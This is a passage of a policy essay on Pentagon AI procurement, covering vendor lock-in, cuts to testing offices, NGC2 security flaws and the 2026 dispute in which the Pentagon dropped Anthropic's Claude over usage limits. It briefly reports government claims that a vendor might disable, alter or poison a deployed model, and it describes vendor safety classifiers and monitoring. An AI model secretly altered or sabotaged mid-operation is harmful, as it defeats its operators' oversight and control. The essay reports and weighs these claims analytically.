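The Army got a better result with the XM-30 combat vehicle. It refused to pay more than $500 million a year to license targeting software for roughly 1,700 vehicles, on top of the price of the vehicles. Officials told GAO they are now looking for a more affordable kind of license.

If the company had asked for the same fee after the Army installed the software in 1,700 vehicles and trained their crews, the Army would have had to pay or give up the targeting aid. The case is good evidence that a buyer has more leverage before it becomes dependent on a vendor. But the dispute was about price, and GAO mentions no disagreement over testing.

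For Project Linchpin, the Army bought test and evaluation services under a separate contract from the one for AI infrastructure. If the testing contractor has no stake in the models, it has less reason to hide a bad result. The Army can also keep the same testers when it replaces a model. This arrangement looks planned rather than the result of lock-in, haste or ignorance, and it can make up for expertise that a program office lacks. The testers still need access to the models, however, and GAO doesn't report whether a failed test has ever stopped the Army from using a model.

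The audit's best example of regular testing comes from USAi, a civilian GSA platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA repeatedly runs the leading models through a set of performance tests and uses the results to decide whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. It also tests products before awarding multiyear contracts. GSA can act on a bad result because its users can switch to another model on the same platform. The military can't simply copy this approach, though, because testing a targeting system is much harder than testing a chatbot for administrative work.

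### The department is slow to write down what it learns

GAO found that the four agencies didn't collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies didn't require them to. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding that it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Officials didn't document the lessons, even though the agency had several other AI purchases for the same purpose.

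GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a repository that GSA manages for all agencies. The Pentagon agreed. It had already planned something similar in 2022, when it told its AI office to work with two other offices on a toolkit for buyers that would include standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025, so suppliers can't be blamed for refusing its clauses before then.

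The guidance that GAO recommended in 2023 has also been slow to arrive. For that audit, GAO asked 13 private companies how they buy AI and compared their answers with the Pentagon's practice. It recommended that the Pentagon write department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each follow with their own. The department agreed with all four recommendations.

GAO lists the first recommendation as "Open – Partially Addressed" and the other three as open. Its latest update on any of them is from May 2025, when the department-wide decision aid was still a draft. The Air Force had said it expected to finish its guidance by January 2026. It has a guidebook, written with MIT, but program offices adopt it inconsistently because it isn't binding, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI. In October 2026,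 the agency suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

Missing guidance and lock-in need different remedies. A model contract clause would help an office that didn't know what to ask for, but would do much less for one whose supplier can refuse with little risk of losing the business.

### The Army's memo on its new command system

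In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $99.6 million contract for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Anduril-led team, which included Palantir, had less than a year to deliver the system to the 4th Infantry Division, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025). Anduril said it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

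On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo advising the Army to treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, describes three main failures of oversight:

- **Access.** Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
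- **Activity.** The system kept no log of what users did, so the Army couldn't tell whether somebody had misused classified information.
- **Software security.** The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary could gain lasting access to the platform without anyone detecting it.

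Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, which doesn't answer the concern about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. According to Collins (2025), the Army had resolved the risks by early October.

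These replies are plausible, since early prototypes often have flaws and security reviews are meant to find them. The Army also says it has changed its procedures. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and Army Cyber Command has been assessing NGC2's defenses alongside the field tests. But the evidence that the problems are fixed comes from the Army and its suppliers, who all want the program to succeed. There doesn't appear to be a public follow-up assessment that outsiders could compare with Chiulli's.

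The flaws look like the result of haste, not lock-in. The Army was only weeks into a prototype and could have abandoned it at much less cost than a system in daily use. It also hired Lockheed Martin to build a competing version, to compare options for the software that integrates the data (U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*). In December 2025, Congress was considering a provision to withhold half of the program's funding until it had enough proof that the system worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

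In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer of NGC2 under a ten-year enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion, and Lockheed Martin switched to helping install Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop (2026). If an official wrote a similar memo in 2029, the Army might have many divisions using the software and no competing version in the field. It could still refuse to authorize an update, but a threat to stop using the system would be much less believable than in September 2025.

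### The test office lost most of its staff

A testing clause does little for a buyer that has nobody to run the test or check the result. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent check on weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in testing. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office oversees them and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

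Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

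The office fell to 30 civilian positions and had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number before the cuts is less certain. GAO's appendix lists positions that add up to 89, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 positions, 106 of them filled. The land warfare group fell from 19 positions to four and had regained only one by January. The cyber group fell from ten positions to five, then recovered to nine.

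The number of programs the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the military had canceled or merged some of them and partly because officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that each of them had more programs, sometimes in areas they didn't know well. They thought the cuts made it more likely that soldiers would receive weapons with undocumented flaws. The testers also depended on a contractor to manage a repository of test data, and they lost access to that data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

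Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting weapons' safety, since the services still do their own testing (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). GAO's evidence doesn't settle the question, because GAO found a loss of capacity and reported the staff's fears but didn't identify a weapon that reached soldiers with a flaw the old office would have caught.

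Some programs may avoid the office altogether. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for prototypes and for systems the military wants to field quickly. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the oversight list, according to an August letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

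The public can also see less of the results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon called a measure to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site on August 17 without any links to them, and posted copies. If the files did contain dangerous information, removing the links did little to protect it. The loss may matter little to a program office considering a supplier, since officials can presumably still get the reports internally. It matters more to outside researchers and to companies that want to show they can do better than the incumbent.

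As of June 2026, the office was analyzing its workforce and workload after questions from Congress. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfill its duties. Warren and Norcross argue that he isn't doing so.

### A good rule for testing AI, and pressure to hurry

The test office also wrote the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems. Courtney quotes the manual's requirement that the government's test data be "independent of the contractor’s training data". This requirement resembles the White House's rule for civilian agencies, so military testers have a good standard for their data even where that rule doesn't apply, but they still need a contract that gives them access to the model.

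But the services don't agree on how much evidence is enough. Each service's testers decide which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample they need and which attacks to simulate. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies an AI model that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would have no obligation to look at the Air Force's results. A second test may be sensible because ships differ from aircraft. But a rival that wants to replace a supplier across all three services could have to go through testing separately for each one, which raises switching costs.

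Hegseth has also pushed the department to test and approve AI faster. In January 2026 he ordered that deployment of the newest models within 30 days of their public release be a main criterion in procurement. Courtney says security approvals routinely take three to six months. If testing takes 60 days and the department meets the 30-day deadline, soldiers will use a model for a month before the results arrive.

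The same order created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him including test and evaluation among the barriers the department was "blowing up". He may have meant slow paperwork rather than the tests themselves. Either way, a supplier doesn't need lock-in to avoid a long test if the department is in as much of a hurry as the supplier.

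Some safety specialists were already worried about the speed of the department's purchases. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescale of the four agreements with AI developers in July 2025 (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

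### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI office is responsible for checking that the department's AI is safe and trustworthy, which the department calls "Responsible AI". In February 2026, the office had filled only three of the ten positions authorized for that work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in those positions. The services and agencies share the testing, so the staff don't have to test every system, but three people can't closely follow what all those offices are doing.

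It isn't publicly clear how many technical testers the AI office employs. Several of its leaders left in 2025, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, DefenseScoop reported. The office's chief technology officer position no longer exists, according to fiscal 2026 budget documents. After the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, experts urged the Pentagon to resume publishing the kind of information it used to provide about the office, according to Vincent. The office's acting second-in-command told Federal News Network that the move under the research and engineering chief has helped it deliver AI more quickly, but delivery speed doesn't measure how well the office tests.

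For its October 2026 audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are, but they suggest that some offices haven't taken the first step of deciding what they want from a system, which comes before any question of whether a supplier will provide it.

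GAO recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and clarify roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. These changes could help offices ask for better terms, but wouldn't by themselves give them the leverage to make a reluctant supplier accept them.

### Congress has ordered assessments by 2028

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act could eventually make testing more consistent. It requires a team from across the department, led by the head of the AI office, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security, ethical principles and documentation of how developers built the models. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets four deadlines:

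| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on AI in each functional area |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

The first deadline has passed, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced the team. The team may exist anyway, because the law requires a briefing to congressional committees but no public notice.

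A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt. The Maven Smart System almost certainly qualifies, but a targeting model used by 40 analysts would not, even if its mistakes could kill people. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) similarly objects that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few users. It also raises concerns about the schedule, since AI companies release new models several times a year and the department has until 2028 to finish its first assessments.

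Congress didn't set a minimum level of performance. That is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves the standard to a team whose leader also runs the office responsible for expanding the department's use of AI. That office includes the Maven Smart System, so the team's leader may end up overseeing an assessment of one of the office's largest programs. The functional leads and service representatives on the team could provide some independence if they have enough staff.

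The section does not directly require suppliers to open their systems to testers. The department must assess Maven by January 2028, but how much it can learn will depend on what Palantir's contracts allow and what the company agrees to show. The legal deadline may give officials a better reason to insist on access. But if they wait until late 2027 to ask, the deadline could weaken their position, because Palantir would know they needed its cooperation within weeks.

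## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced an Anthropic AI model that its forces were using in a war, because the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use it. Much of the correspondence is public because Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

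### Claude before the dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users delivered through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 Anthropic signed its two-year agreement with the CDAO, one of four agreements each capped at $200 million.

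Anthropic's usage policy for defense work was looser than its commercial policy, allowing, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The platform companies agreed to this policy, so the limits on classified work depended partly on their agreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known.

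### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026. In an AI strategy memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. According to Tillipman, he also told them to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

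From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be very grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

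The Pentagon mainly objected to a company having any say in the matter. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the forces had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role" in operations and that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in one of them.

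The two sides describe Anthropic's approval role differently. Michael later said that Anthropic had told the department in December it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to make that call during a battle. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to how Claude was used in the operation.

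The government's position doesn't require Anthropic to be hostile. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief on the government's side, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. This is an argument about dependence, and it would apply equally to Palantir.

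### Two threats and a designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats implied opposite views of whether the military could do without Claude.

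Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

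The formal paperwork followed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. (The D.C. Circuit's opinion dates the order to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

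### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that had taken a few days to negotiate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". OpenAI has disclosed only parts of the text, and Tillipman notes that the company hasn't said what kind of agreement it is.

The disclosed text of OpenAI's agreement allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence oversight. OpenAI says these apply "as they exist today". After a public backlash, Altman announced on March 2 that the agreement would also bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

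Suppose the Pentagon buys phone location data from a broker and wants a model to search it for people who visited certain foreign consulates. The data includes thousands of Americans. Even if government lawyers conclude that the search is lawful, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance might forbid it. Under OpenAI's clause, the lawyers could argue that the search is aimed at foreign agents and that any surveillance of Americans is unintentional. Tillipman argues more generally that the word "intentionally" in the clause could make much of the prohibition ineffective, because nobody has publicly defined "domestic surveillance".

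OpenAI also says it keeps technical safeguards, which it calls its "safety stack". The models run only in the cloud, and the company controls access, monitors use, and can update the classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the contract | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Any lawful use, with references to existing law and a clause on intentional domestic surveillance |
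| Who interprets them | Anthropic reportedly wanted the power to enforce its own limits | In practice, the government |
| Technical control after delivery | None | Access, monitoring and classifiers, according to OpenAI |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it accepted weaker wording but kept stronger controls. Tillipman thinks the government accepted the deal because it removes the risk that a vendor will disable a model mid-operation. That is hard to reconcile with the safety stack, since a company that controls access could presumably interrupt an operation more easily than Anthropic could have. She also asks which term takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. Based on the January memo, she thinks the department would probably expect the request to go through. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about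 a rival that had just taken his company's place.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security law.

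In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read the definition as aimed at covert acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

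By then the government had dropped much of its original case, including the argument that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining concern was that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that the department decides when to deploy a new version and had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change.

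Lin also made clear that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors. Her March order let it move to other providers, and her August ruling doesn't require it to buy Claude. The government was expected to fight the August decision, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under § 4713. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as reported by Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular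 overreach’*. The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Henderson in the minority, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude presented a risk covered by the law.

The rulings concern different statutes, so both could stand, but they differ on what prompted the government to act. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), treats Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the designation. Lin concluded that the refusal alone wouldn't have led to these measures. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and that the punishment came the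 day after Amodei's public statement.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in the executive's favor. The case was still open in November, and the designation under § 4713 remains in force.

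### How long the switch took

In March the Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. According to Tillipman's summary of the Post's account, commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic withdrew it before a replacement was ready.

By early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified AI workloads had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He spoke 195 days after Hegseth announced the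 designation and nine days after the 180-day deadline for removing Claude.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (in Spanish in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The department had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean summary (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

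So replacing the model took roughly seven months. I can't be more exact, partly because Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He had also argued for the designation, which gave him a reason to present the switch as easy. It is unclear when Maven itself switched. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026), an article for investors, still described Maven on August 30 as running Claude "at its core". Michael was in a better position to know, but he gave no date.

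The break may not have covered all of Anthropic's products, either. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. It isn't clear whether Michael's 90 percent figure takes that use into account.

The department doesn't appear to have published what the switch cost. Contractors bore some of the expense. Their trade associations told the California court that member companies had to reengineer products built with Claude. There is also little evidence on whether the military ended up with worse models. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed GenAI.mil's limited features, such as its lack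 of tools for building agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Retesting is the part of switching vendors that matters most for safety. Before the dispute, cloud providers and the Pentagon independently tested each new Claude model before the military used it. The replacement models presumably went through similar tests, but no public results show whether the deadline shortened the testing.

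### The platform stayed

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, it was deepening its commitment to Maven, the Palantir platform Claude had run on. On March 9, ten days after Hegseth announced the designation, his deputy ordered officials to make Maven a program of record. Nobody in the department seems to have proposed leaving Palantir.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told analysts, "We have a product that allows you to switch out models," according to Prior. Replacing the model still required rewriting the "model orchestration", the software that passes tasks to models and uses their answers. Prior describes this rewrite as slow and costly on classified systems.

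In the earlier notation, *S* for the model layer was low enough for the Pentagon to accept during a war. *S* for Maven is probably much higher, because by Sankar's count more than 25,000 people build on the platform, and everything they have built would have to move. So the break with Anthropic is weak evidence that the Pentagon could leave Palantir, or credibly threaten to. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and now wants several, but he was talking only about models.

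### The supplier wanted the stricter limits

The third premise of the argument from dependence is that the government wants stricter safety terms than the supplier offers. That premise fails in this dispute, because Anthropic wanted the stricter limits and the government wanted them removed. If lock-in had been stronger, Anthropic might have kept its limits, and the military would have had less freedom to use Claude in autonomous weapons. If Claude wasn't ready for that use, greater dependence on the supplier would then have made military AI safer.

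Limits on use are separate from safety terms, but Anthropic's argument against autonomous weapons was about safety: it said Claude would make too many mistakes. A good test could have supported or refuted that. The two sides could in principle have agreed to lift the ban once Claude's error rate in an independent test fell to a certain level. But in the published record they argue mainly about who decides, so such a clause might not have satisfied the Pentagon.

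Anthropic's head of public sector said in a declaration that the company didn't perform or supervise the evaluations of Claude, and that testers used prompts that resembled real tasks. The government didn't contest this and relied on it in court. So the Pentagon could test Claude independently while, by Michael's account, it was relying on that one model. This is some evidence against the claim that dependence weakens testing, though the public record doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether Claude ever failed one.

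### What dependence gave Anthropic

The military's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage, but not enough to prevent the break. Anthropic's two limits stayed in force for about two years while the military came to rely on the model. The phase-out had to last six months because the forces couldn't stop using Claude immediately, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also suggests that officials doubted they could manage without Claude.

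The Pentagon switched suppliers despite the cost. It must have thought that removing the limits was worth more than the cost of switching, though not necessarily for its use of Claude alone. Every other AI supplier was watching, and going through with an expensive switch would make it easier for the Pentagon to convince the next company that it would do so again. The effect is similar to a government committing in advance to ignore switching costs, as in Cabral and Greenstein's model. Lin also concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and she considered this evidence of illegal retaliation.

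### Powers that no ordinary customer has

The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic, as an ordinary customer can when it dislikes a supplier's terms, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the department instead turned to a rarely used security law.

The full set of measures gave the Pentagon much more leverage than canceling its own agreement would have. Cancellation would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, plus whatever it earned through platforms such as Palantir's. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was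 already in force.

Even a threat of that size didn't change Anthropic's mind. The company said dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. In the bargaining examples with the testing clause, a supplier gives in when refusing costs more than accepting the clause, but a company that treats a limit as part of its purpose may refuse anyway.

The courts have since taken away some of the Pentagon's powers and left others in place. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected the designation under § 3252, but the designation under § 4713 stands unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the panel. Hegseth never had to defend in court his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the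 D.C. ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The Pentagon could try to use the same powers to make a supplier that refused a test accept one. But a designation removes the supplier from the department's systems, so the threat is believable only against a company the military can do without. Designating Palantir would mean giving up Maven. The Defense Production Act might work better on a supplier the military can't replace, because it would keep the software running, but an order to deliver software wouldn't guarantee an honest test.

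## Whether more competition would raise safety standards

In 2026 the Pentagon showed that it could leave an AI supplier, and it used that freedom to remove two limits rather than to get a new test. The argument from dependence assumes that a buyer who can leave will ask for more safety. If that assumption is wrong, adding suppliers could leave standards unchanged or lower them.

### The case for competition

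*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that a large buyer can regulate an industry by deciding what it will buy. Companies that want the contract have to meet the buyer's standard, and the improvements can spread to what they sell elsewhere. The paper's main example is the US military, which it calls the world's largest single customer, with a budget of $916 billion. It also cites NASA's Apollo program, whose strict reliability requirements led contractors to develop better electronics and software that civilian industries later used. The paper suggests that AI companies meeting a set risk benchmark could get easier access to contracts.

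Competition should make a buyer's safety benchmark more effective, because if one supplier refuses it, another may accept. A rival also has good reason to tell the buyer about weaknesses that the current supplier would rather not disclose. The General Services Administration's USAi platform, which tests several companies' chatbots and can drop one that performs poorly, is close to this ideal.

But a large buyer does not make a market competitive. Apollo's success may owe less to the number of bidders than to NASA knowing what it wanted and being able to check whether it had received it. The Pentagon is also a smaller AI customer than its total budget suggests. Its four agreements of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, a small sum for companies like Google. Palantir got over 40 percent of its revenue from federal contracts in the second quarter of 2026. So the government is a minor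 customer for AI models, which it can buy from several suppliers, but a major customer for Palantir, whose Maven system has few alternatives.

Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of meeting strict standards keeps some companies out, which can reduce competition. They also don't think market forces alone can protect the public.

### Competing by dropping limits

A few days after OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon, Sam Altman told his staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Tillipman takes this as a sign that competition limits how many safeguards the government will accept.

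The remark shows that the head of a leading supplier expected a rival to offer looser limits than his own. Altman was guessing about a competitor, so the remark doesn't show that xAI had made such an offer. He was also defending an unpopular deal, and according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he used the prospect of a less careful rival to argue that OpenAI should stay involved. He was talking about limits on use, not testing.

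Later events fit his prediction fairly well. In February, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that in late April Google agreed to "all lawful use" of Gemini on classified systems, in a contract reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. By May 1, seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, had classified agreements with the Pentagon. All seven agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web, which concludes that the Pentagon will replace any company that sets limits with one that doesn't.

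The number of suppliers went up and the limits got weaker. But the suppliers dropped their limits because the Pentagon made that a condition of the work. If the Pentagon had asked for low error rates instead, they might have competed on those.

The suppliers could have resisted together. On February 27, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). If every developer had insisted on the same bans in its contract, the Pentagon would have had nobody to switch to. But when there are several capable developers, the Pentagon needs only one to accept a contract without those bans.

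Competition can also favor safeguards, because a supplier with a better product can insist on more of them even when it has rivals. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Fortune (2026) reports that he had told staff at an earlier meeting that the government was willing to let OpenAI build those safeguards.

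AI companies also compete for customers and staff outside the military. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's added clause on domestic surveillance to a public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. In this case, competition pushed OpenAI toward a stricter term. Google accepted the term "any lawful government purpose", but in February, after an internal ethics review, it had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). Its withdrawal doesn't stop other companies from doing that work.

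### More bids and worse performance

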